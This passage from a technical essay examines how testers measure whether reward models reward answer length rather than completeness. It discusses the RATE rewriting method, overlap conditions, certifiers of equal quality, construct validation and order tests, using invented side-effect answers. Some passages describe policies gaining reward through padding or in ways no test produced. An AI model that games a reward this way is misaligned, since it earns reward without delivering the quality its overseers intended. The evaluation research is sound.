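Nobody can observe both versions of an answer, so RATE asks a language model to write the missing one. In their experiments, Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o, with instructions such as to make an answer longer or shorter but "change *nothing* else". Write $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ for a rewrite of $y$ that removes the feature and $\text{Re}(y, 1)$ for one that adds it. The obvious measurement for an answer with the feature is the reward of the original minus the reward of the rewrite:

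$$R(x, y) - R(x, \text{Re}(y, 0))$$

If the rewriter also corrects spelling, this difference includes the reward for better spelling. RATE therefore has the model put the feature back, and compares the two rewrites with each other:

$$R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(y, 0)\big)$$

Both texts have now been through the rewriter, so both have corrected spelling. For an answer that starts without the feature, the model adds it and then removes it, and the difference is

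$$R\big(x, \text{Re}(y, 1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 1), 0)\big)$$

The estimate of the ATT is the average of these differences over the answers that started with the feature, and the estimate of the ATU is the average over the rest. The overall effect is the mean of the two, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

### Why the errors can cancel

To see when this works, divide an answer into three parts: the feature $f$; the properties $u$ that the rewriter never changes, such as the topic; and the properties $v$ that it may change, such as spelling. Reber and colleagues make two main assumptions:

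1. Rewriting errors don't depend on the direction. After a rewrite, $v$ has the same probability distribution whether the rewriter was adding the feature or removing it.
2. Rewards add up. The reward is $g(x, f, u) + h(x, v)$, so the value of good spelling, for example, doesn't depend on whether the answer has the feature.

Take an answer with the feature, and let $v'$ and $v''$ be its changeable properties after one rewrite and after two. The expected difference between the two rewrites is

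$$\big[g(x, 1, u) + \mathbb{E}\,h(x, v'')\big] - \big[g(x, 0, u) + \mathbb{E}\,h(x, v')\big] = g(x, 1, u) - g(x, 0, u)$$

The averages of $h$ cancel because $v'$ and $v''$ have the same distribution. Because the reward is additive, the remainder also equals the difference the feature would have made in the original answer, spelling mistakes included. If the rewards are bounded and the answers are a random sample, RATE is correct on average, and its error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of answers. Reber and colleagues offer the theorem only as proof that the method can work under some conditions.

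### A feature that should earn nothing

The researchers also tested the method on a feature whose true effect they could predict. Whether a film review starts with a vowel should not affect its reward score. They took IMDB reviews, added typing errors only to those that started with a vowel, and scored them with an open reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. The typing errors lowered the scores, so a method that ignored them would wrongly attribute the drop to the vowel.

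In one version of the experiment, 30% of the words in the vowel reviews had typos. One review began "It wsa great to see" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see" and also corrected all the typos without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. When it changed the opening back to "It was great to see", the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the opening vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. RATE compares the two rewrites instead and gives an effect of 0.

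The averages followed the same pattern. As the researchers added more errors, both the plain comparison of reviews and the single rewrite made a vowel look increasingly harmful, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

This is good evidence that RATE removes errors that the rewriter makes in both directions. But spelling is an easy case, because a rewriter can correct it both when adding an opening vowel and when removing one.

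In another test, they replaced the reward model with a program that classifies reviews as favourable or not, which should not respond to length, and varied the share of long reviews among the favourable ones from 50% to 100%. RATE's estimate again stayed near zero, while the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the correlation between length and favourability grew. This doesn't show that RATE can separate length from completeness, because although a longer rewrite may well contain more information, a program that only detects praise should not score it higher for that.

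In a further test, they estimated the effect of helpfulness on the scores of a reward model called ArmoRM, while varying how often helpful answers in the data were also complex. The estimate from the plain comparison rose with this correlation, while RATE's estimate stayed nearly constant, as it should if RATE ignores accidental correlations in the data. But RATE's estimate would also stay constant if the rewriter made answers more complex whenever it made them more helpful, because the estimate would then include the same extra reward for complexity in every dataset.

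### Why adding and removing completeness do not cancel

The assumption about direction fails for completeness. A rewriter that adds two side effects will usually add words, and one that removes them will usually remove words. Length therefore has a different distribution in the two directions, and the averages of $h$ no longer cancel. If the rewards still add up, the expected estimate is

$$g(x, 1, u) - g(x, 0, u) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{add}}\,h(x, v) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{remove}}\,h(x, v)$$

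The last two terms are the reward for the extra words. Collecting more answers or rewriting a third or fourth time doesn't shrink them, because the complete versions are always longer.

RATE can report the same effect for two reward models that reward different features. Suppose both models start from 0.1. The first adds 0.3 for each side effect, regardless of length, and the second adds one point for every 60 words, regardless of content. Both give A a score of 1.0 and C a score of 1.6. If the rewriter turns A into C and back again, RATE reports an effect of 0.6 for either model, although the first rewards only completeness and the second rewards only length. Their scores differ on B, the padded answer, which would get 1.0 from the first and 1.6 from the second. But a rewriter asked to change completeness is unlikely to produce B.

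Checking the rewriter by rewriting each answer twice also fails here. Reber and colleagues suggest comparing the rewards of the original answers with the rewards after two rewrites, which should match if the rewriter changed only the target feature. When they rewrote the sentiment of answers from a set of chatbot conversations, the rewards didn't match, which revealed unwanted changes. But if a rewriter turns A into C and C back into A, the reward goes from 1.0 to 1.6 and back to 1.0. The check doesn't detect the words that the first rewrite added, because the second rewrite removes them.

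A rewriter sometimes fails to remove everything it added. In one example from Reber and colleagues, an answer lists the advantages of solid-state drives, starting with "Smaller form factors available". When asked to lengthen the answer, GPT-4o wrote fuller sentences, and when asked to shorten that version, it kept some of the new information, including that the drives suit compact devices. The rewards were 0.134 for the original, 0.174 for the longer version and 0.163 for the shortened one. RATE compares the last two, which gives an estimated length effect of about 0.010. Comparing the original with the longer version would have given 0.040. Part of the difference may come from tidier writing, which the estimate should exclude. But if some of it comes from information that survived the shortening, the estimate also excludes part of the effect of lengthening the answer. The estimate for a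 feature tied to others can therefore be too high or too low, depending on which changes remain after the second rewrite.

The assumption that rewards add up is also doubtful for completeness, because the value of 36 extra words depends on what they say.

Better rewriting would reduce the ordinary errors but wouldn't solve this problem. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for explaining what reward models respond to, also adds features to answers and removes them. To check the edits, it used two language models to score rewrites for 50 pairs of answers on a scale from 1 to 10. The top scores were reserved for small edits that changed the target feature and preserved the rest as far as possible. An edit that names two more side effects could add 36 words and still score 10, if the change couldn't be made in fewer.

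There is no settled definition of an ideal rewrite. Srivastava and colleagues define it as the answer that would have resulted from setting one attribute to a new value, including any effects on other features. They consider such rewrites intractable to produce, so they approximate them with a language model instructed to change other attributes as little as possible. The definition and the instruction lead to the same rewrite when the attribute is a stray typing error. When the attribute is completeness, the definition allows other features to change as a result and gives the 90-word answer, while minimizing changes to length gives the 54-word one.

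### When the rest of the answer gives the feature away

A tester could avoid rewriting altogether by collecting thousands of existing answers and comparing complete ones with incomplete ones that are otherwise similar. This requires overlap: among answers that match on everything the tester adjusts for, some must have the feature and some must lack it. If $S$ is the information that the tester adjusts for, the condition is

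$$0 < P(F = 1 \mid S) < 1$$

If every answer that names five effects has 90 words and every answer that names three has 54, a tester who adjusts for length cannot compare the two kinds of answer at the same length.

Gui and Veitch (2022) study a more general form of the problem in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*. An analyst who wants to know whether polite emails get faster replies should adjust for anything else in the emails that affects the reply. Adjusting for the whole text seems safest, but the text determines whether an email is polite, so the probability that an email is polite given its text is always 0 or 1.

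They call the violation apparent because the analyst doesn't need to adjust for all of the text. Some of it reflects only politeness, some reflects only other matters such as the topic, and some reflects both. The analyst can discard the first part and adjust for the rest. To avoid sorting the words by hand, they train a language model to predict the outcome for each text twice, once as if it were polite and once as if it were not. They then compare polite and impolite texts with similar pairs of predictions.

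The correction can reverse a conclusion. Polite complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau were 3.8 percentage points less likely than others to get a response within 15 days. After adjustment, the estimated effect of politeness was a 20-point increase in the likelihood of a timely response, with a 95% confidence interval from 17 to 23. Gui and Veitch also simulated outcomes for Amazon reviews, with a known true effect of 1.0. In one setting with strong confounding, using the predictions alone gave an average error of 0.376, and their method reduced it to 0.059. The method's 95% intervals still contained the true effect only 84% of the time, so they somewhat understated the uncertainty.

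As Gui and Veitch state, this works only if the remaining text leaves some doubt about whether the feature is present. A tester can check this condition by estimating how well the two predictions identify the complete answers. If the reward model responds to length and nearly all the long answers are complete, the predictions may reveal which answers are complete, in which case the condition is violated.

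They estimate a controlled direct effect, which also fits completeness poorly because it holds fixed any text that depends on both the feature and something else. An answer includes a sentence naming dizziness both because the writer wanted to be complete and because the drug causes it. Holding such sentences fixed would leave out most of what makes the answer complete.

### Isolated effects and missing information

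Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, distinguish a feature's natural effect from its isolated effect. The natural effect includes the effect of whatever usually comes with the feature. The isolated effect compares texts with and without the feature while keeping the distribution of all other language the same in both groups. For the drug answers, the natural effect of completeness would include the effect of the extra words, while measuring the isolated effect would require complete and incomplete answers to have the same distribution of lengths.

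The isolated effect also requires overlap, which Lin and colleagues note excludes any feature that the rest of the text fully determines. They think the condition usually holds in practice because analysts adjust for an incomplete description of the text, such as counts of certain kinds of words or a language model's numerical representation of a passage. Such a description rarely determines whether the feature is present.

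But leaving things out causes omitted-variable bias. If the description records topic and tone but not length, the estimate for completeness will include the reward for extra words. Lin and colleagues limit how large this bias can be. Write $\tau_s$ for the effect computed with the incomplete description and $\tau^*$ for the true isolated effect. Then

$$|\tau_s - \tau^*| \le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D$$

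Here $\sigma$ measures how badly the description and the feature together predict the outcome, and $\nu$ grows as overlap gets worse. The analyst chooses $C_Y$ to represent how much the missing information could matter for the outcome, and $C_D$ to represent how much it could matter for the weights that balance the two groups. Dividing the size of the estimated effect by $\sigma\nu$ gives a robustness value. If the estimated effect is 0.6 and $\sigma\nu$ is 2, the robustness value is 0.3, and missing information could reverse the effect's sign only if $C_Y C_D$ exceeded 0.3.

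A richer description usually improves the predictions but worsens overlap, because it is more likely to reveal whether the feature is present. In a test on Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, the improvement in prediction outweighed the loss of overlap. As Lin and colleagues increased the number of word categories in the description from two to nine, their estimates moved closer to the known effect.

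Their results on real data were less clear. They used Reddit posts to compare two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide, and checked their estimates against a clinical trial. Every description gave a confidence interval that included both the trial's result and zero. One of the most detailed descriptions had very poor overlap, and compressing it to 200 numbers brought its estimate within the trial's margin of error.

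A middle course of this kind may not exist. If the description includes the word count, overlap may be very poor. If it omits the word count, the estimate includes length. A wider range of answers would help with overlap, since some writers pad incomplete answers and others list five effects tersely. This variation can separate features that merely tend to occur together. But no dataset can contain two answers that differ in the number of effects and match in both total words and words per effect, because total words equals the number of effects times the words per effect.

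### What the estimates still say

The methods still measure something when features move together, but it isn't the effect of completeness alone.

| Method | What it estimates for completeness | What remains mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| RATE | The effect of an editing instruction, as one rewriter carries it out | Every change that the rewriter makes in one direction and undoes in the other |
| Gui and Veitch's adjustment | The effect of the text that depends on completeness alone | Little, but it leaves out most of the added content |
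| Lin and colleagues' isolated effect | The effect among answers that match on a chosen description | Anything missing from the description, such as length |

Designers can use the effect of an editing instruction to predict what a policy would gain by learning the same edit. If telling a rewriter to name all the side effects raises the reward by 0.6 on average, a policy that learns to do this will earn about 0.6 more. The sign of the effect can also help designers detect errors. If the reward fell when an answer became more complete, either the reward model or the rewrites would be faulty, however much length contributed to the change.

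Testers can learn more by giving several instructions, such as naming all five effects at whatever length is natural, naming all five in 54 words, and adding 36 words with no new information. The invented reward model that counts side effects would add 0.6 for either of the first two edits and nothing for the padding. The one that counts words would add nothing for the 54-word version and 0.6 for the padding. If a real reward model gave about the same gain for every way of naming five effects, designers could say it rewards completeness without worrying much about the ambiguity, as in the harmless cholesterol case.

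A mixed result is harder to interpret. Suppose the 90-word version gains 0.6 and the 54-word version gains 0.2. The larger gain may come from length itself or from the fuller explanations, which a patient might also value. Designers should report both figures with the instructions that produced them, because an average would depend on how often the rewriter chose each version.

These figures don't show how large the gain should be. Testers can get a standard for comparison by showing the same pairs of answers to human judges. Reber and colleagues add that a reward model's sensitivity doesn't directly show how a language model trained on its scores will behave. Training may raise the language model's reward in ways that no rewriter produced during the test.

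## Who certifies that quality has stayed the same

Every invariance test relies on someone's judgement that two answers are equally good. When a reward model scores the padded drug answer B 0.3 higher than A, a tester calls this an error only because someone has judged that B's 36 extra words don't help the patient. If the extra words do help, the higher score may be correct.

This suggests a general objection to invariance tests:

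1. An invariance test needs pairs of answers of equal quality.
2. Someone other than the reward model must certify that the answers are equal.
3. Developers built the reward model because they had no independent measure of quality at hand.
4. The available certifiers, whether people or programs, may share the sensitivity under test.
5. The test therefore either assumes its answer or measures how far the reward model agrees with the certifier.

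A reward model can't certify that quality has stayed the same in the pairs used to test it. It would judge two answers equal in quality whenever it gave them equal scores, so it would always pass the test.

The raters whose choices trained the reward model are hardly better judges of whether quality has stayed the same. Suppose a tester counts two answers as equal when each wins half of these raters' comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted chance is 50% exactly when the two scores are equal, so a reward model that fits the raters perfectly gives every such pair equal scores and passes every test. If padding sways the raters, they choose a padded answer over an equally good shorter one more than half the time. The tester then excludes the pair as unequal, so the test never exposes the reward for padding.

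### Passing because there is nothing to test

If a feature is part of what makes an answer good, even a perfect certifier would find no two equally good answers that differ only in that feature. Every reward model, including one that scores answers at random, then meets the requirement that such pairs get equal scores, because there are no pairs to test.

A tester who reports that a reward model failed an invariance test for completeness must have used a pair of answers in which one was better, or in which something else changed to make up for the difference in completeness.

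Vacuous passes also occur in practice when a tester can't produce a valid edit. For example, *DynaCF* gives a training pair a sensitivity score of zero if it has no valid edit. A pair whose scores stayed exactly the same through several valid edits also gets zero, and both pairs keep their full weight in training. This rule avoids penalizing a pair because of an unreliable edit, but a zero can then mean either that the preference is stable or that it wasn't tested. Testers can avoid this confusion by reporting the number of valid pairs for each feature along with the pass rate.

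### Tasks with checkable answers

Developers who use reward models often have a way to measure quality, but it is too expensive to use on every response. A pharmacist couldn't score a million answers about side effects, but could check 500 pairs of answers against the drug's leaflet. For some tasks, a program can check the answer. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says reward models are appealing because they estimate quality where there are no verifiers or human judges, but each of these examples has one or the other.

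Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, used mathematics problems to test process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They generated 5,000 solutions, put a deliberate error into half of them, and kept 4,687 after removing unusable cases. They then made three kinds of edit that should not affect whether a solution is correct: adding steps that restate earlier ones, reordering steps that don't depend on each other, and opening steps with phrases such as "Clearly". Write $Y(x)$ for a solution's correctness, 1 or 0, and $\mathcal{A}(x)$ for the edited solution. The edits aim to guarantee that

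$$Y(\mathcal{A}(x)) = Y(x)$$

so correctness can't justify any change in the score.

The scores often changed anyway. Restatements raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's score by more than 10% in 47.6% of solutions, and reordering raised Math-Shepherd's score by that much in 32.8%. The confident phrases had less effect, raising scores by that much in at most 13.9% of solutions for any of the five models.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. These models score a whole solution by averaging the scores of its steps. If a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar{r}$, adding $m$ restatements with an average score of $\bar{r}_{\text{ins}}$ changes the total by

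$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar{r}_{\text{ins}} - \bar{r})$$

Adding two restatements that score 0.9 to three steps that average 0.7 raises the score by 0.08. The longer solution scores higher even though no part of the model rewards length directly. Restatements that score below the average lower the score, as they did slightly for Math-Shepherd. Because they changed some solutions' scores more than others, the correlation between Math-Shepherd's scores and correctness still fell by 0.128 from its initial 0.381.

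Shihab and colleagues also had three graduate researchers check 500 edited solutions without knowing their scores. The reviewers rejected 3.6% of the solutions with restatements, 1.1% of those with confident phrases and 11.3% of the reordered ones, mostly because a step had moved ahead of something it depended on.

These error rates are too low to explain the main results. Even if 11.3% of all the reordered solutions were invalid, and Math-Shepherd raised the score of every invalid one by more than 10%, at least 21.5% of the solutions would still be valid and have scores inflated by that much. An imperfect certifier can therefore be useful, as long as its errors are rarer than the effect being tested.

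But a correctness label measures only one part of quality. Each of the three drug answers names only real side effects, so A, B and C would all get the label "correct". A test that relied on this label would fail a reward model for scoring C above A, even though C is more complete.

The label also leaves out clarity. A restatement that wastes an expert's time may help a student keep track of a long proof, and a valid reordering may make the proof harder to follow. One of the confident phrases that Shihab and colleagues describe as semantically vacuous is "Without loss of generality", which asserts that the case under discussion covers all the others. Adding it to the wrong step makes the argument worse even if the final answer remains right. Shihab and colleagues rightly conclude only that correctness can't justify the changes in score, and don't claim that nothing else could.

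Developers also have less need of a reward model in mathematics, because a program can often check the answer. Shihab and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results apply to other kinds of tasks. A reward model whose scores are unaffected by restatements in algebra might still reward padding in medical advice.

### Certifiers with different weaknesses

The objection is only that certifiers may share the reward model's sensitivity. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer varies by certifier.

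The worry is most serious when a language model is the certifier. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models and automatic evaluation metrics do the same job, and that both are susceptible to spurious correlations. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model judges on pairs of answers, one of which was objectively correct. A second model rewrote the wrong answer to include something that might sway a judge, such as unusual information, while trying to keep it wrong. The error rate of a small judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

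Lai and colleagues also built a harder set, made up only of pairs that had already misled a different model. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time, and Doubao-Seed-1.6, another commercial model, 20.4% of the time. These rates overstate how often the models would err on ordinary answers, but they show that one model can be a much safer certifier than another.

Careful human review can catch mistakes in the test itself. To build the harder set, Lai and colleagues began with 1,341 pairs in which the model Qwen3-32B had chosen the supposedly wrong answer whichever answer came first. Four trained annotators then compared the answers. In 163 pairs, or about 12%, the two answers agreed, so the model had not made a mistake. The annotators were less independent on open-ended questions, where they checked their judgements against the consensus of three other language models.

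Removing hasty raters may not help much. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared language models' descriptions of their own traits with ratings of their behaviour. It relied mainly on human ratings because language models that act as judges might share biases with the models they rate. Excluding people whose median response time was under 30 seconds didn't meaningfully change the results. Excluding fast raters is different from giving raters more time or information, though. For the drug answers, information probably matters more than time, because someone without a leaflet still has to guess whether the fifth side effect in answer C is real, even after ten minutes.

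Mechanical checks have the advantage that a confident tone can't sway them. *DynaCF* makes its edits with fixed rules, such as removing headings or repeated sentences, and a program then compares each edited answer with the original. The program applies these checks:

| Type of answer | Minimum overlap in words or symbols | Must keep all numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and safety | 55% | No |
| Code | 75% | Yes |
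| Mathematics | 85% | Yes |

The program also rejects an edit that is empty or identical to the original.

The thresholds allow some harmful edits. Deleting two side effects from C would shorten it from 90 words to 54, and keeping 60% of the words is enough to pass the check for chat. The program doesn't check numbers in chat answers, so it would also accept a change in the dose from 10 milligrams to 100. *DynaCF*'s rules aren't designed to make either change, but the check wouldn't catch these errors if they did. *DynaCF* acknowledges that its edits may occasionally alter useful information.

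The check also rejects some good edits, such as changing "nausea is common" to "many patients feel sick", because the two phrases share no words. A mechanical check is unlikely to have a reader's biases, but it measures similarity of wording, which is a poor substitute for equal quality.

### Validating a measure without a perfect standard

Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, discuss a test that treats counting the dots in a figure as a sign of compulsive rigidity. The test can be checked against a psychiatrist's ratings, but there is no reason to assume that the psychiatrist is right whenever the two disagree. In their example, the psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, and counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity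 as that.

Their solution is construct validation. Researchers state what a measure should predict if it measures what they think it does, then check many of those predictions, so no single comparison has to serve as the final standard.

They give the thermometer as an example of how a measure can become more trusted than the standard that first supported it. People originally judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust the mercury column because it roughly matched what they felt. Observers then found that they agreed well about its readings, and that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Later, the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands. By then, nobody would have rejected a thermometer because a room felt warmer than the reading.

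A tester could validate a reward model in a similar way. Suppose the tester thinks the model responds to completeness rather than length. The score should fall if a pharmacist removes a real side effect from an answer, or if someone replaces one with an invented side effect of the same length. It should stay the same if an editor repeats a sentence. Patients who read higher-scoring answers should be able to name more of the side effects afterwards.

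These predictions rely on a leaflet, an editor's judgement and a memory test, which are unlikely to share a source of error. An editor who likes long answers may mistake padding for explanation, but that preference can't change what is on the leaflet.

Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to varied predictions than to many similar ones. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, likewise look for agreement between independent methods, since two measures that use the same method may agree because of the method. Ten language models that all rate A and B as equal in quality might therefore provide little more evidence than one, especially if they were trained on similar text.

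Outside evidence can help designers decide whether to endorse a reward model's sensitivity to a feature. Cronbach and Meehl cite Gulliksen's point that if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores on an intelligence test, the gain in scores does not count against the test, but if it improves only the scores, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Similarly, if extra words raise the reward and also help patients remember more, designers have a reason to accept the higher reward. If the words raise only the reward, they are probably padding.

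This approach doesn't identify the cause of every failed prediction. If the reward rises after an editor repeats a sentence, the reward model may be rewarding length, the tester may be wrong that repetition is useless, or the editor may have accidentally added information. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to revise a theory after such a result, but require new data to test the revision.

The approach can sometimes put limits on how much of a score reflects the intended quality. In one example, scores on a creativity test correlate 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which researchers have defined as irrelevant to creativity. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the variation in scores is irrelevant. The scores also correlate 0.60 with a relevant laboratory task, which suggests that at least 36% of the variation is relevant. The relevant share therefore lies between about 36%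 and 84%.

A tester can't use a correlation with length to calculate the same upper limit for completeness, because length isn't independent of completeness. If reward has a correlation of 0.40 with word count, the whole correlation might come from the information in the longer answers.

Construct validation also takes a lot of work. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

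### Asking only which answer is better

Testers can avoid much of the difficulty by giving up the requirement that the two answers be equally good. An order test uses a pair in which one answer has clearly higher quality $Q$, and requires the reward model to score it higher:

$$Q(x, y) > Q(x, y') \quad \Rightarrow \quad r(x, y) > r(x, y')$$

A certifier needs much less precision to establish that one answer is better than another than to establish that the two are equally good. Let $\Delta$ be the true quality of the first answer minus that of the second, and let $\hat{\Delta}$ be the certifier's estimate, which is never wrong by more than some $e > 0$. If $\hat{\Delta}$ is greater than $e$, the first answer must be better. But if $\hat{\Delta}$ is zero, the true difference could be anything from $-e$ to $e$, so the certifier can't be sure that the answers are equally good.

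Testers can even use a certifier who shares the suspected bias if they put the feature in the worse answer. If someone who likes confident writing still prefers the hesitant answer, the bias can't explain that preference. Lai and colleagues built their pairs this way, putting the feature that might sway the judge in the wrong answer. Testers still have to check that the rewriting hasn't accidentally made the wrong answer right.

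Order tests can also be informative about constitutive features. A reward model that gives every answer the same score would pass every invariance test but fail an order test that compares C with A.

Hassell and colleagues ran both kinds of test on language models that grade answers. For the order tests, they made an answer worse, for example by adding an unsupported claim or removing part of it, and checked whether the grade fell. On school mathematics problems, the small model Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict after fewer than 4% of the edits that should not have mattered. But it detected at most 10% of the edits that made a solution worse, so it was stable mostly because it didn't respond to edits of either kind. Hassell and colleagues acknowledge that, without correct labels, an audit can't certify that a stable verdict is valid.

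Their results also show that order tests depend on how clearly the edits lower quality. When a different language model wrote the edits, the share of worsened answers that the graders detected changed by an average of 7.5 percentage points, while the failure rate on the invariance tests changed by only 0.5 points.

### What a correct ranking leaves open

A reward model can pass every order test and still over-reward a feature. Suppose one gives 0.3 for each real side effect an answer names and up to 0.2 for padding. A heavily padded answer with three effects scores 1.1, and a concise answer with four scores 1.2. The answer that names more effects always scores higher, so the reward model ranks every clear case correctly. But padding can add two-thirds as much to the score as a real side effect, and best-of-n selection will choose a padded answer over a concise one with the same effects.

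Viswanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that quality comes in whole-number levels $u$ and that, apart from a constant, the reward is

$$r = s\,u + \eta, \qquad |\eta| < \frac{s}{2}$$

where $s$ is the reward for one level of quality and $\eta$ is the effect of everything irrelevant. An answer that is at least one level better gains at least $s$, while the irrelevant effects can take back less than $s$, so the better answer always wins. Two equally good answers can nevertheless have scores that differ by almost $s$. If $\eta$ is spread evenly over its range, the chance that their scores differ by more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of $s$ is $(1-\epsilon)^2$. For a tenth of a level, that is 81%.

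Existing reward models show a similar pattern. Viswanathan and colleagues used a part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark in which each prompt can have several correct answers, and counted two scores as equal if they differed by no more than 10% of the range for that prompt. Skywork V1 scored the correct answer above the incorrect one in 99.2% of comparisons, but gave equally good answers equal scores in only 42.4%. For a prompt asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, it gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Farah scored slightly below Jack Sock, who did not win a title there that year.

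The 42.4% depends on a judgement that responses are equal in quality, so someone still has to certify that they are. Viswanathan and colleagues assume that all correct answers to a prompt are equally good and all incorrect ones equally bad. This is reasonable for questions about Wimbledon winners but less so for wrong answers in general, since leaving out one side effect is a smaller mistake than describing the wrong drug.

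A metric can also work on easy comparisons but fail on close ones. *RECOM* (2026) tested automatic metrics on answers to open-ended questions from Reddit. Cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts, separated real matches from random ones by about two standard deviations, so it could detect whether an answer was on topic. But the differences it found between five language models were all below a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to rank the models meaningfully.

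Testers can make order tests more demanding by choosing answers that are closer in quality and adding more of the suspected feature to the worse one. If a concise answer with four side effects scores higher than every padded answer with three, the padding must add less to the score than one side effect does. Testers can detect a smaller bias toward padding only by using answers that differ less in quality, such as a pair in which one answer explains a single side effect slightly better. Certifiers will disagree more often about such pairs, and once the difference is smaller than their margin of error, they can no longer say which answer should score higher.

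## Length and completeness

An answer can sometimes become more complete without getting longer. Answer B names three side effects in 90 words, 36 of which are padding. Replacing the padding with two more effects would produce answer C, which is also 90 words long. This wouldn't work for answer A, which has no padding.

### The shortest complete answer

Suppose that naming and properly explaining a side effect takes at least 18 words. An answer that covers $k$ effects then needs at least $18k$ words. Write $L$ for its total number of words and $s$ for the words it uses beyond the minimum:

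$$L = 18k + s, \qquad s \ge 0$$

A and C are both at their minimum, so $s = 0$, while B has $s = 36$. If $s$ is at least 18, a writer can replace padding with another side effect without changing the length. When $s = 0$, each new effect adds 18 words, and any cut removes an effect or part of an explanation.

The minimum of 18 words per effect depends on how much explanation the designers want. Naming five effects in 54 words leaves only 10.8 words for each, but that would be enough for a designer who only wanted a list. Steps in mathematical reasoning can also be too short. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoLD* that extremely short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning.

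For some prompts, people can agree on the minimum. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) collects 304 prompts that need only a short answer, such as questions about capital cities and requests for a single line of code. It pairs each prompt with the shortest answer that is still correct and clear, and measures $s$ as the number of characters a language model writes beyond that answer. Across 76 models, the typical excess varied by roughly a factor of ten.

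Borisov and colleagues revised or removed prompts when reviewers disagreed about the minimum. They would probably have revised or removed a question about side effects, because reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether to explain what low blood pressure feels like.

### What each comparison changes

The total length $L$, the number of effects $k$ and the padding $s$ satisfy $L = 18k + s$, so a tester can't change one of them without changing at least one of the other two.

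| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | Effects named | 36 more words, all padding |
| B to C | Total words | 2 more effects, 36 fewer words of padding |
| A to C | Padding (none) and words per effect | 2 more effects, 36 more words |

Comparing A with B best tests whether padding earns reward, although B is also less dense, naming one effect every 30 words instead of every 18. Length can't explain a preference for C over B, but a reward model might prefer C because it names more effects or because it wastes fewer words.

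As noted earlier, the invented scores don't show how much of C's lead over A comes from its length. One formula that fits them is

$$r = 0.1 + 0.15\,k + \frac{L}{120}$$

On this description, C gains 0.3 from its two extra effects and 0.3 from its 36 extra words, so half of its lead comes from length. But substituting $18k + s$ for $L$ gives

$$r = 0.1 + 0.3\,k + \frac{s}{120}$$

Now the two effects account for the whole lead, and only padding is rewarded for its length. The two formulas give every answer the same score, so no experiment could show which is right. They would differ if some effects took 10 words to explain and others took 30, because the first formula would give more reward for the effects that take longer to explain. But those effects might also matter more to the patient.

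Designers can find the problem without settling this question. Under either formula, 18 words of padding earn 0.15, and 18 words explaining a new side effect earn 0.30. Designers can object to rewarding the padding and still accept the reward for the new side effect.

### Information mass

Researchers have also tried to separate length from information in ordinary answers. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose that a judge's view of an answer's quality has two parts:

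$$Q \propto D + H$$

Here $D$ is desirability, which covers properties such as correctness and consistency and is supposed to be independent of length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length.

They tested this by having GPT-4 answer 805 instructions, then answer them again with directions to change the style or content. GPT-4 also judged the new answers against the originals. If the directions made no difference, the new answers would win 50% of the time.

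One experiment tripled the length of an answer without adding information by pasting the original three times. These answers won less than half the time, so the judge wasn't rewarding length alone. In another experiment, GPT-4's concise answers won 16.0% of the time and its detailed answers won 65.8%.

All ten reward models scored the detailed answers highest on average and the concise ones lowest. Hu and colleagues describe this as length bias. But the instruction for detailed answers asked for all relevant aspects of the topic, so the test is closer to comparing a short answer with a more complete one than with a padded one. A reward model that rewarded completeness but not padding would produce the same ranking. The pasted answers, which repeat themselves three times, are closer to a test of padding, but an extreme one because the repetition is obvious.

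Hu and colleagues measure information mass by conditional entropy, which is roughly the amount of content in an answer that the instruction doesn't determine. Conditional entropy is a poor measure of useful information, because an invented side effect can add as much entropy as a real one. In their experiment, answers filled with broad, unrelated details had about the same entropy as the originals but won much less often.

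Entropy can also rise while answers get worse. When GPT-4 wrote answers averaging 708 words, they won 71.2% of comparisons with its original answers. Answers averaging 913 words had higher entropy but won only 67.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less desirable, for example because they are less consistent. That may be true, but they don't measure desirability separately, so a change in it could explain any result that entropy doesn't. Their explanation also implies that desirability isn't independent of length after all.

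### Comparing answers of similar length

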